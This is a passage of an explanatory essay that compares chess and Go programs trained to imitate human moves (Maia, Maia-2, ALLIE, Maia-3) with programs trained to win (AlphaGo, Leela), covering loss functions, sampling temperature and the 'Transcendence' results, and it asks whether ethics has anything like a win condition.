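# Learning chess and Go from human moves or from wins, and whether ethics has a win condition

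## Two things a game program can be trained to do: match the human move or win

Chess and Go are board games for two players who take turns and see the whole board, with no dice or hidden cards. Computer programs have learned both games in two ways. In imitation learning, a program learns from records of human games to predict the move a person made in each position. In the other method, the program plays games, the rules determine who won, and training makes winning play more likely. Programs trained to win can beat the best human players, while a program trained only to predict human moves picks up human habits, including bad ones. The difference is also relevant to ethics, where human judgments are plentiful but philosophers disagree about whether there is a win condition like checkmate.

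### How chess and Go end

Under the Laws of Chess that FIDE (2022), the international chess federation, approved for play from January 2023, each player's objective is to checkmate the opponent, which means attacking the king so that the opponent has no legal move. Checkmate ends the game immediately. A player who resigns or runs out of time also loses, unless the opponent could not have given checkmate by any series of legal moves, in which case the game is a draw. The game is also a draw if the player to move has no legal move but the king is not under attack (stalemate), if neither side could ever give checkmate, or if the players agree to a draw. An arbiter may have to rule on a touched piece or a faulty clock, but the result does not depend on anyone's judgment of who played better.

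In Go, Black and White place stones on the empty points of a 19 by 19 grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. Tromp and Taylor, in *The game of Go*, set out the rules in ten short clauses. Play stops after two consecutive passes. Each player then scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point that connects only to their own stones, and the higher score wins. Because Black moves first, the players often agree beforehand to add a fixed amount to White's score. If that amount is 5.5 and all 361 points belong to one side or the other, Black needs 184 points to win, since 183 would lose to White's 178 plus 5.5.

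Go players usually agree which stones are dead and remove them, rather than playing on until every one is captured. If they cannot agree, Tromp and Taylor's version of the rules lets them continue, and after four consecutive passes the players score the board exactly as it stands. A rule like this, which determines the winner regardless of what the players think, is a win condition. A computer can apply it without evaluating how good any move is.

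### Policy, value and tree search

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game programs, describes the classic design as a search function combined with an evaluation function. The search function looks ahead, as a human player does mentally, and the evaluation function scores how good each position is. Alan Turing proposed this design for chess in a 1952 paper, and Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also used it.

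A program needs the evaluation because it cannot search to the end of the game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced DeepMind's program AlphaGo, lists about 35 legal moves per position and a game length of about 80 moves for chess, and about 250 legal moves per position and a game length of about 150 moves for Go. That gives roughly 10¹²³ possible sequences of moves in chess and 10³⁶⁰ in Go.

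AlphaGo uses two learned estimates to reduce the search. The policy, written p(a | s), gives each legal move a in position s a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few promising moves. The value, v(s), estimates how likely a position is to be won, so the search can stop long before the game ends and use the estimate instead. If a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a value of 0.4 could mean 70 wins and 30 losses in every 100 games from that position.

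Tree search is how the program looks ahead. The older method, minimax, in principle tries every move and assumes that the opponent will find the best reply. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, samples some lines of play and skips others. In AlphaGo, it runs many simulations, each starting from the current position and following possible continuations. At every step, the simulation takes the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the move's average evaluation in earlier simulations. The other is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. A move with probability 0.6 that has been tried eleven times gets a bonus proportional to 0.05, while an untried move with probability 0.1 gets one proportional to 0.1, so the search eventually tries unlikely moves too. When a simulation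 reaches the edge of the explored tree, the program evaluates the new position and updates the averages for all the moves that led there. After the last simulation, it plays the move it has tried most often.

### Elo ratings

An Elo rating expresses playing strength as a number computed from game results. In the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.50 per game, where a draw counts as half a win. A 200-point lead raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, and a 400-point lead to 0.92. After a game, a player's rating changes by the actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by a coefficient that is 20 for an established adult player rated below 2400. Such a player who beats an opponent rated 200 points higher therefore gains (1 − 0.24) × 20, or about 15 points.

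The zero of the scale is arbitrary, and a gap between two ratings is meaningful only if both come from the same pool of players. For this reason, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) warn in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* that the internal ratings of Leela, an open-source chess program, are not comparable with human ratings on the website Lichess. The formula also doesn't account for how a player won, so an ugly win raises a rating as much as a brilliant one against the same opponent.

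### The two training targets

A single human game can supply examples for either kind of training. Suppose White is to move in the middle of a game that White later won. To learn to imitate humans, a program is given the position and the move White chose, and to learn about winning, it is given the same position and the final result, +1. McIlroy-Young and colleagues, who built the human-move predictor Maia, express the contrast as two questions, "What move should be played?" and "What move will a human play?"

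Imitation learning needs a score for predictions, and the usual one is the loss

−log p(a | s),

where a is the move the human made. Training pushes this number down. With natural logarithms, a program that gave the human's move a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51 on that example; at 0.1 the loss is 2.30, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. Only a probability of 1 brings it to zero. The first stage of AlphaGo's training worked this way, on 30 million positions from an online Go server.

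For winning, the aim is to make the expected result as large as possible:

maximise E[z], where z is the final result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw).

In AlphaGo this was the second stage, which Silver and colleagues describe as adjusting the policy "towards the correct goal of winning games, rather than maximizing predictive accuracy". The two stages use nearly the same formula. During imitation, each step changes the network in the direction that raises log p(a | s), where a is the human's move. In the second stage, the program plays against earlier versions of itself, a is its own move, and the step is multiplied by z, so all its moves in a game become more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. This also makes poor moves in won games more probable, but over many games the moves that tend to go with winning become more probable overall.

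The value estimate is also trained on results, by reducing the squared error (z − v(s))², where z is the actual outcome and v(s) is the predicted one. Results are much scarcer than moves, since a game of 200 moves contains 200 choices and only one result. When Silver and colleagues trained a value network on complete human games, it memorised outcomes, with an average error of 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. They then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself, and the two errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

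### One position, three moves

Suppose that in some position human players choose among three moves. They play A 60 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent. Suppose also that A goes on to win 45 per cent of games, B 50 per cent and C 70 per cent, with no draws. The average imitation loss of a program in this position is

−[0.6 log p(A) + 0.3 log p(B) + 0.1 log p(C)].

The table gives this loss for four ways of playing, with the share of games that each would win.

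| How the program plays | A | B | C | Average loss | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the human frequencies | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 | 49% |
| At random | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.10 | 55% |
| Almost always A | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.85 | 45% |
| Almost always C | 1% | 1% | 98% | 4.15 | 70% |

The human frequencies have the lowest loss of the four, and no other set of probabilities could do better. Write q for the human frequencies and p for the program's probabilities. The loss at q minus the loss at p equals the sum, over the three moves, of q × log(p/q). The natural logarithm of x is never larger than x − 1, so this sum is at most the sum of q × (p/q − 1), which is the sum of p minus the sum of q. Both sums are 1, so the difference in loss is at most zero, and it reaches zero only when p equals q for every move. This makes the loss a strictly proper scoring rule, which *Strictly Proper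 Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines as one where a forecaster gets the best expected score only by issuing the true distribution.

A perfect predictor that picks its moves at the predicted rates therefore wins 0.6 × 45 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 70 = 49 per cent of its games. After training, its designers could instead have it always play the move predicted to be most likely, which here lowers the score to 45 per cent. A program trained to win learns to play C and wins 70 per cent. It would be a poor model of people, because it would match the human move one time in ten, while a program that always chose A would match it six times in ten.

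The numbers are invented to make the most popular move the worst one, which is why choosing at random beats the perfect predictor. Where the most popular move is the best one, a predictor that always plays its first choice and a program trained to win will play the same move. A list of positions and human moves cannot show whether the popular move is the best one, because it leaves out results, such as C winning 70 per cent of the time. Real programs show a similar difference between predicting moves and winning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that a network trained on expert moves predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only from games against itself, but lost to AlphaGo Zero.

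The 70 per cent also depends on who plays the rest of the game. Silver and colleagues define the value of a position relative to the policy that both sides follow from then on. A move that sets a trap may win 70 per cent of games between beginners and far fewer between masters. If both sides play perfectly, every position has one fixed result, but chess and Go programs can usually only estimate it.

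### The parallel with ethics

Human moral judgments are like the human moves in this example. Suppose researchers describe a broken promise to a large group of people, and 60 per cent call it wrong, 30 per cent call it permissible and 10 per cent say that keeping the promise would have been wrong. A model trained to predict the answers has its lowest loss when it gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The 10 per cent may be right, but the training examples wouldn't show it, just as a list of human moves doesn't show how good C is. A chess player who suspects that the majority is mistaken about C can have a program play it a thousand times and count the wins. Someone who suspects the majority is mistaken about promises would need another measure, and the question is what in ethics, if anything, corresponds to a win.

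## Engines that predict human moves, mistakes included

Maia, a chess program from 2020, learned from records of human games, and nothing in its training rewarded winning. Maia Chess, the project's website, describes it as trained "to play like a human rather than to win". Tests of Maia and its successors show which human errors such a program learns to make.

### Nine networks for nine levels of skill

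The games came from Lichess, a free website where people had played over a billion games. McIlroy-Young and colleagues sorted them by the players' ratings into nine bands of 100 points, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. The average Lichess rating is 1525 and only a tenth of players are above 2000, so the bands cover the broad middle of the site's players. They trained a separate neural network for each band on 12 million games.

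McIlroy-Young and colleagues took the network design for Maia from Leela, the open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Leela needs no more than 12 million games to go from random moves to superhuman play, so each Maia had plenty of data by that standard. Unlike Leela, the Maia networks learned to predict the next human move. They also play without any tree search. When the researchers added a small search of ten simulations, the networks' accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Search makes a program stronger, presumably by steering it away from tempting moves that turn out badly, but people at these levels often play those moves.

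The test used 10,000 games per band from December 2019, a month excluded from the training data. It left out the first five moves by each side, which many players have memorized, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, leaving about 500,000 positions per band. The measure was move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a model's first choice is the move the human played.

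McIlroy-Young and colleagues used weakened versions of strong engines for comparison. Chess websites commonly create opponents for beginners by limiting how far Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, can look ahead. The researchers tested 15 such versions, along with eight versions of Leela saved at different stages of its training. The table gives the best result for some of these versions and the band of players on which each achieved it.

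| Program | Best accuracy | Players it predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, search depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900s |
| Stockfish, search depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900s |
| Stockfish, search depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900s |
| Leela, weakest version | 26.3% | 1100s |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900s |
| Maia 1100 | 50.8% | 1200s |
| Maia 1300 | 51.8% | 1400s |
| Maia 1500 | 52.2% | 1700s |
| Maia 1700 | 52.7% | 1800s |
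| Maia 1900 | 52.9% | 1900s |

Limiting Stockfish's search makes it easier to beat but doesn't make it play like a weak human. All the versions predicted strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest version predicted even beginners best. Leela was more accurate, but its versions were no better at targeting a particular skill level. One version of middling strength matched 40 per cent of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

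Each Maia model was most accurate at predicting the moves of players in its own rating band or slightly above it, and its accuracy fell for players rated further above or below. Even the worst pairing, the 1900 model predicting 1100-rated players, reached 46 per cent, as high as any version of Leela or Stockfish reached in any band.

### The pawn move to b6

All the models predict good moves more easily than bad ones, since good moves, such as taking back a piece, are often obvious. But Maia also predicts many bad moves. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) reports that Maia's first choice matches about a quarter of players' horrible blunders, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it.

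The same announcement gives an example from a real game. White has a large advantage and a pawn on b5 with two tempting moves, advancing to b6 or capturing on a6. The advance looks strong because it attacks Black's queen, but the queen escapes by capturing on c5, and White loses most of the advantage. The capture, bxa6, opens up that side of the board and is decisive. The player chose b6. The Maia models for ratings of 1100 to 1400 all predict b6, and the models for 1500 to 1900 all predict bxa6.

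When Maia's first choice is a blunder, the model has given that move a higher probability than any other, including the right one. This would not happen if human mistakes were random slips that weaker players made more often. Suppose 1100-rated players found the right move in some position 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picked at random among 30 bad moves. Each bad move would then turn up in 1.3 per cent of games. A well-trained model would put the right move first at every rating, though with a lower probability at lower ratings, and its first choice would never match a player's blunder.

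Players of similar strength therefore tend to make many of the same mistakes in the same positions. The three quarters of severe blunders that were not the model's first choice need not be random either, since some may have been its second or third. More data from the same players would not remove a shared mistake from the model's predictions. If most 1100-rated players push the pawn to b6, training on another million of their games will only strengthen the model's prediction of b6.

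McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, but not which move they would make. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The test set had equal numbers of blunders and other moves, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The network scored 67.7 per cent from the board alone, and 71.7 per cent when also given the players' ratings, the remaining time and Stockfish's evaluation of the position. For positions that many players had faced, a related network predicted with 76.9 per cent accuracy whether more than a tenth of those players had blundered.

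The labels for these experiments came from Stockfish's evaluations of the positions, not from the human moves. The researchers converted Stockfish's scores into chances of winning by counting how often players with such scores had gone on to win. The moves alone do not show that b6 is a mistake, just as they did not show that C was the best move in the invented position. If people's moral errors follow patterns too, a model trained on their judgments will reproduce them.

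### Maia-2 and the knowledge behind a weak move

Because the nine Maia networks were trained separately, their predictions could vary erratically from one rating to the next. They might predict that a 1300-rated player would find the right move, a 1400 would play a terrible one and a 1500 would find the right one again, though real players rarely improve like that. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as part of its input. It sorts ratings into categories and learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each category. These numbers adjust the network's attention, which controls how much weight it gives to different features of the position.

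Tang and colleagues tested how smoothly the predictions changed with rating. In 27 per cent of positions, the probability Maia-2 gave to the correct move rose with every step up in rating, compared with 1 per cent for the original Maia. A clean switch from a worse move to the best one, as with b6 and bxa6, occurred in only about 22 per cent of positions for Maia-2 and 17 per cent for the original. Changing the opponent's rating altered Maia-2's predicted move at most 6 per cent of the time, while changing the player's own rating altered it up to 22 per cent of the time.

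In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones. To find out what the network had learned about these positions, they trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the numbers inside it. The classifiers were right about 96 per cent of the time, and the rating setting made almost no difference. At low settings, the network still contained information about the threat, but the move it chose usually did nothing about it.

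Next they froze the rest of the network and retrained only its last layer, which turns the internal numbers into move probabilities. They did this separately for each of 71 concepts, training the layer to choose the best move that Maia-2 already chose at its highest skill setting. At settings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. When they trained the new layer only on internal numbers from the highest setting, the share at low settings still reached 80.0 per cent.

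Maia-2 thus plays weak moves in these positions because it learned to predict them, not because it failed to represent what was on the board. This evidence covers only concepts that describe the current position, not plans several moves long. Maia-2 also trained on games by both strong and weak players, so a network trained only on 1100-rated play might represent less.

### ALLIE, Maia-3 and the limits of prediction

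*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes ALLIE, an engine trained on 91 million Lichess games. ALLIE predicts the next move in a game as a language model predicts the next word in a text. It also predicts how long a person would think, with a correlation of 0.70 to the actual times, and when they would resign. It resigned in 86 per cent of the positions where the human did and almost never elsewhere. One player who faced it on Lichess liked that it "makes human mistakes" rather than the absurd ones a weakened Stockfish makes.

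Separate categories for each rating would be wasteful, since few games exist for any exact rating and a 1500-rated player is much like a 1505-rated one. ALLIE instead learns two embeddings, one for a very weak player at 500 and one for a very strong player at 3000, and blends them. For a player rated k, the input is

e(k) = γ · e(weak) + (1 − γ) · e(strong), where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500.

At a rating of 1500, γ is 0.6, so the input is 60 per cent weak and 40 per cent strong. At 1505 the input is 59.8 per cent weak, so neighbouring ratings get nearly identical inputs.

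Maia-3 uses the same method with end points of 0 and 5000. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) published it in *Chessformer* in May. They trained it on fast games from January 2023 to July 2025, giving equal weight to each 100-point rating band from 600 to 2600. In the released version, CSSLab's *Maia-3*, users can set both players' ratings and the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most probable move. At a temperature of zero, it always plays that move.

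The table compares the systems on one set of 884,049 positions from Lichess games, which Zhang and colleagues had assembled.

| System | How it takes in the rating | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (2020) | A separate network for each band | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | An embedding for each category | 52.0% |
| ALLIE (2024) | A blend of weak and strong embeddings | 55.7% |
| ALLIE with search (2024) | The same | 55.9% |
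| Maia-3 (2026) | A blend of weak and strong embeddings | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model not built for chess, scored 53.7 per cent on the same positions, higher than both earlier versions of Maia.

Some of Maia-3's accuracy comes from seeing earlier positions in the game. A small version matched 54.0 per cent of human moves from the current position alone and 55.4 per cent when it also received the previous seven positions. The earlier positions help because people follow plans and show their habits. A program trying to win could do without this information, since the best move does not depend on how the position arose, apart from details such as castling rights and repeated positions.

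Six years of work raised accuracy by only about five percentage points, and Monroe and colleagues think predictions for weak and average players are close to a ceiling of around 50 per cent. Different people make different moves in the same position, and one person may choose differently on another day, so no model can match all of those moves with a single first choice. Models fitted to one person do better. Maia Chess reports up to 65 per cent accuracy for versions of Maia trained further on an individual's games.

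Strong players are more consistent, and larger networks predict them noticeably better. Search also starts to help with stronger players. It made ALLIE more accurate for players rated 2300 and above, whereas it had made the original Maia less accurate for players up to 1900. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) took Maia-3's 16 most probable moves in each position, added Stockfish's evaluation of each, and trained a small network to correct the probabilities. This reduced the average imitation loss by 4 per cent for players rated 2800 to 2900, 12 per cent for 2900 to 3000, and 22 per cent above 3000. At that level, people avoid most of the moves that calculation refutes, so predicting their moves becomes more like finding good ones.

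Carlson also had to remove eng
ines' moves from the human data, because a model trained on them would have learned to imitate engines. Before filtering, between 76 and 98 per cent of the positions in the samples rated above 3000 came from accounts that Lichess had labelled as computer programs or flagged for breaking its rules.

Go has a similar program. KataGo's *Extra Networks* includes a network from July 2024 trained to predict human moves across ranks and historical periods.

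### What a rating brings in

None of these systems is told which moves are good, yet Maia-3 plays better moves when set to 2600 than when set to 1100. The difference comes from the rating, which Lichess, like FIDE, computes from game results. The 1900 band therefore consists of moves by people who regularly beat 1700-rated players.

So even an engine that only imitates human moves uses the win condition, because its training games are sorted by player rating, and ratings are calculated from game results. This sorting is coarse. A rating reflects a player's results over many games but labels all of their moves alike, so a 1900-rated player's blunders go into the 1900 data along with the good moves. Over millions of games, though, the ratings are enough to separate b6 from bxa6. Without the results, a program could still learn from the same archive how people play on average, but it would have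 no 1900 setting.

The networks also make some direct use of results, because they learn to predict who will win the game as well as the human's move. CSSLab notes that Maia-3's win predictions are forecasts for a game between humans, not an engine's judgment of the position.

Someone building a model of moral judgment with a similar setting would have to rank the people whose judgments it copies. Ranking them by education, by reputation or by how often they agree with one another would each mean choosing whom to trust. Chess ratings don't require that choice, because a player with no reputation can reach 1900 by winning.

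### The same architecture with two sets of teachers

For Maia-3, Monroe and colleagues used Chessformer (2026), a neural network architecture that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit of input. They also trained a version called Leela-CF for the engine Leela. Leela-CF learned from a fixed collection of games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself in 2024, rather than from games of its own. It was trained to predict how the earlier program's tree search had divided its choices among the possible moves.

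| | Maia-3 | Leela-CF |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | Human games on Lichess | Leela's games against itself |
| Target for each position | The move a person played | The search's distribution over moves |
| Rating as input | Both players' ratings | None |
| Size | 79 million parameters | 191 million parameters |

Both are cases of imitation. In the invented position, people chose A, B and C 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. Suppose a search program, given the same position, chooses them 5, 15 and 80 per cent of the time. A network trained to predict the search minimises its loss by matching those figures, so it gives C the highest probability. If it picks moves at those rates and the moves win as often as before, it wins about 66 per cent of its games instead of 49.

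To measure Leela-CF's strength, Monroe and colleagues put it into the full Leela engine, which adds search, and played it against the same engine with an older network of about the same size. In 2,000 games at the fastest setting, Leela-CF won 846, lost 223 and drew 931, a score of 65.6 per cent, or a lead of 112 Elo points. At two slower settings, its lead was 111 and 105 points. Versions of Leela with Chessformer (2026) networks also won three online computer tournaments that included Stockfish, beating it in the final of one.

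The lead of over 100 points comes from comparing a new network with an old one inside the same engine, so it reflects the architecture. It cannot be compared with the ratings Maia-3 can be set to, which come from human players on Lichess. Maia-3 and Leela-CF also do not make a perfectly controlled comparison, since Leela-CF is more than twice as large and competes with search. In early trials, the team tested the effect of the teacher by training networks on games produced by two different kinds of Leela network, and the resulting players were almost equally strong. Monroe and colleagues concluded that the strength of the program being copied mattered far more than the type of network inside it.

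Learning by imitation therefore doesn't always make a program play like a human. Maia-3 learned human mistakes because its examples came from people, while Leela-CF learned from choices that a search had already improved. That search used estimates of who would win, which the earlier Leela had learned from the results of its own games.

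## When an imitator plays better than the people it copied

Maia 1100 learned to predict the moves of players rated 1100 to 1199. Its Lichess profile shows a rating of 1459 in blitz, a fast form of chess, which is roughly 300 points higher than theirs. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing it to facing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

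*Transcendence* (Zhang and Malach, 2024) names this engine as its main inspiration and explains the effect with an auditorium full of 1000-rated players. On stage, a beginner faces a 1400-rated opponent. Before each of the beginner's moves, everyone in the audience shouts a suggestion, and the beginner plays the loudest one. A few people will overlook an attack on the queen, but if most of them notice it, the queen is safe. As long as different people blunder at different moments, the beginner plays better than anyone in the audience.

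### Why exact imitation cannot beat the best teacher

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, the research paper of the same name, turned this idea into a definition and several proofs. (The lead author is Edwin Zhang, not the Yiming Zhang who led the work on ALLIE.) Suppose k people supply the training games, and person i plays move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y | x). A reward function r(x, y) gives each move a score, for example 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. The average reward R(fᵢ) is what person i's moves would score on average over a set of test positions. A model f̂ achieves transcendence when

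R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ),

so it has to score higher than the best of its teachers, not just higher than the average one.

A perfect imitator cannot do this. Assume that each training example is equally likely to come from any of the k people, and that the model has unlimited data. Its loss is then lowest when its probabilities equal the average of theirs, for the same reason that the human frequencies had the lowest loss in the three-move position:

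f̂(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x).

Expected reward is a sum of scores weighted by probabilities, so averaging the players' probabilities also averages their expected rewards, and R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ). The model's expected reward therefore cannot exceed the best player's. If three players find the best move in 30, 40 and 50 per cent of positions, the model finds it in 40 per cent.

A lower temperature can change this result. To play at temperature T, the program raises each move's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability towards the likelier moves. Near zero, the most probable move gets nearly all of it. Zhang and colleagues' formula uses exponentials of the probabilities instead, but it has the same limit as the temperature approaches zero. They prove that the program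 beats the best teacher at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it would beat that teacher by always playing the most probable move.

At low temperature, the model usually plays the move with the highest total when its teachers' probabilities are added up, which is why Zhang and colleagues describe low temperature as a majority vote. The move needs more support than any other, but it doesn't need a majority or to be any teacher's favourite. In an example similar to one that Zhang and Malach illustrate, one player chooses the left-hand move of three 55 per cent of the time and the middle one 45 per cent, while another chooses the right-hand move 55 per cent of the time and the middle one 45 per cent. The averages are 27.5, 45 and 27.5 per cent. If the middle move is the right one, a model with a temperature near zero almost always plays it, though each player misses it 55 per cent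 of the time.

### Scattered errors and a shared trap

Whether a vote helps depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose two positions have ten legal moves each. In the first, players find the best move 40 per cent of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over the other nine, at about 6.7 per cent each. In the second, 55 per cent of players choose the same tempting but wrong move, 35 per cent find the best move, and the remaining 10 per cent are spread evenly over the other eight moves.

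At T = 0.5, the program squares each probability. When the errors are scattered, the best move gets 0.4² = 0.16 and the nine mistakes together get 9 × 0.067² = 0.04, so the best move's share is 0.16/0.20, or 80 per cent. When players share a trap, the tempting error gets 0.55² = 0.30 and the best move gets 0.35² = 0.12, so the error's lead grows.

| Temperature | Scattered errors: plays the best move | Shared trap: plays the best move | Shared trap: plays the tempting error |
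|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 29% | 71% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 14% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

When the teachers' errors are scattered across different moves, the model sampled at a temperature near zero always plays the best move. When many teachers fall for the same trap, the model always errs, which is worse than the teachers, who found the best move 35 per cent of the time.

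Two of Zhang and colleagues' proofs describe ways scattered errors can arise. In the first, a single player sometimes plays perfectly and otherwise moves at random. If the player is perfect a third of the time, they find the best of ten moves in 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1 = 40 per cent of cases. In the second, one player is perfect in openings, one in middlegames and one in endings, and each moves at random elsewhere. In any position with ten moves, the specialist always plays the best one and the other two each play it 10 per cent of the time, so the average is again 40 per cent. If the three phases are equally common, each player alone also finds 40 per cent of the best moves, while the model at a temperature near zero finds them all.

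Real games contain both kinds of position. If 30 per cent of positions contained such a trap and the players' errors were scattered in the rest, the players would find the best move 38.5 per cent of the time, and the model, sampled at a temperature near zero, would find it 70 per cent of the time. The model would stay ahead until about 63 per cent of positions contained traps. It could therefore beat the players it copied over whole games while doing worse than they do in every position with a trap, though counting best moves ignores how serious each mistake is.

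Maia seems to be in this situation. The 1100 version plays well above its training band, but its first choice in the position with the tempting pawn move is b6, so at a temperature near zero it would play b6 every time. The same holds for the blunders Maia-2 makes at its lowest rating setting in the million positions that Jiao and colleagues studied. A lower temperature could only make those blunders more frequent.

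### Chess players rated below 1000, 1300 and 1500

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three models called ChessFormer (2024), which are unrelated to Monroe and colleagues' Chessformer (2026). The models trained on Lichess games from January to October 2023, one using only games by players rated below 1000, another below 1300, and the third below 1500. Each learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. The models were given no board or rules, and the records included the result but not the players' ratings. The rating limits kept strong players out of the data, so filtering the games by rating cannot explain any improvement over the players they copied.

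Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, which the researchers had rated at 1552, 1842 and 2142 by matching them against Maia on Lichess. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, where a model chooses moves at the frequencies it learned, neither beat its cap, as the proof for exact imitation predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed the ratings in its data at any temperature.

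The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the model capped at 1000 had played at a temperature of 0.001. For each move, they sampled 100 more from the same model at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised that chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points, from 37.8 to 39.95 per cent, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the picture of a weak player who plays reasonably until making one serious blunder. The share of moves that were Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6 to only 29.6 per cent.

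Zhang and colleagues explain the failure of the model capped at 1500 by a lack of diversity. A 1000-rated player, they suggest, resembles a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player is not a 2000-rated player with random mistakes added. As a measure of diversity they used the entropy of the moves people chose in a position,

H = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n,

where n is the number of legal moves. It is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all moves are equally common. Averaged over positions that occurred more than 100 times in a million games, it was highest for the players below 1000 and lowest for those below 1500.

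This supports the explanation, but only for openings and some endings, since most positions in the middle of a game occur only once. Entropy also does not show whether a vote helps or harms. It is 0.86 in the position with scattered errors and 0.49 in the one with the shared trap. If 55 per cent had chosen the best move in the second position and 35 per cent the error, the entropy would still be 0.49, but a low temperature would have raised the share of best moves from 55 to 100 per cent. Distinguishing the two cases requires Stockfish's evaluations or the results of games.

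Lower temperatures also helped language models answer questions about passages from Wikipedia. But Zhang and colleagues write that the effect removes errors and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not devise. In their theory, lowering the temperature cannot produce such solutions, because the most probable move is always one that at least some of the teachers already play.

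### Imitators of strong players fall short

Anderson and colleagues wrote that every version of Maia plays above the level it was trained on. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, disagree about the strongest version, Maia 1900. They accept that the weakest Maias seem to beat the players they imitate, but found that as those players get stronger, the models improve much less than the players do. They write that even at a low temperature, Maia 1900 plays hundreds of Elo points below the average of its band. Its Lichess blitz rating of 1686 is consistent with this. From Maia 1100 to Maia 1900, the ratings of the imitated players rise by 800 points, while the engines' ratings rise by only 227.

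In Go, too, programs that learned only by imitating the games of top experts and masters had not got beyond the middle of the expert range on online servers, according to Jacob and colleagues.

A more direct test comes from 7,483 Lichess games in which 2,412 people played against versions of ALLIE or against Maia. Zhang and colleagues, who built ALLIE, tested one version that drew its moves at the predicted frequencies and another that always played the most probable move. Against opponents rated around 2500, the first performed like a 2136-rated player. The second, set to imitate a 2500-rated player, reached 2260. Always choosing the most probable move therefore added about 120 points, but the engine was still 240 points below its opponents. That gap closed only when the team added tree search.

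The proofs do not cover this shortfall because they assume a model that can match its teachers' probabilities exactly, and a real network sometimes gets them wrong. When a strong player finds a move by calculating several moves ahead, a network without search has to predict the result of that calculation from the position alone. A wrong prediction is the network's own error, not one copied from a teacher, so lowering the temperature will not remove it. The ALLIE team noticed that, without search, their engine lost pieces in ways that strong players do not.

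Jacob and colleagues report one exception, which fits this explanation. Maia 1900 plays as well as its rating band in bullet, the fastest form of online chess, where people have little time to calculate and rely on intuition. Carlson's experiments with Maia-3 also fit it. Even for players rated above 3000, the human's move was among the network's 16 most probable moves 99.7 per cent of the time. Adding Stockfish's evaluations improved the predictions most, by 41 per cent, where a tactic refuted the network's first choice and the human had avoided that move. The network usually included the human's move among its likely candidates but did not detect that another move failed.

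An imitator thus beats its teachers when the slips that a vote removes outweigh the mistakes that the network adds. This happens with players rated 1100, because they make many slips and do little deep calculation. Players rated 1900 and above play better than their imitators.

### Specialists and combined knowledge

A model can outperform its sources in ways other than voting. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call the effect of voting skill denoising and add two others, skill selection and skill generalization. To study them, they built a fictional world from a network of real facts based on Wikidata, an online database, and gave everything in it an invented name so that no language model could already know the answers. Simulated experts, each with some facts right and others wrong, then wrote paragraphs about this world. A language model trained on those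 paragraphs had to complete sentences about it.

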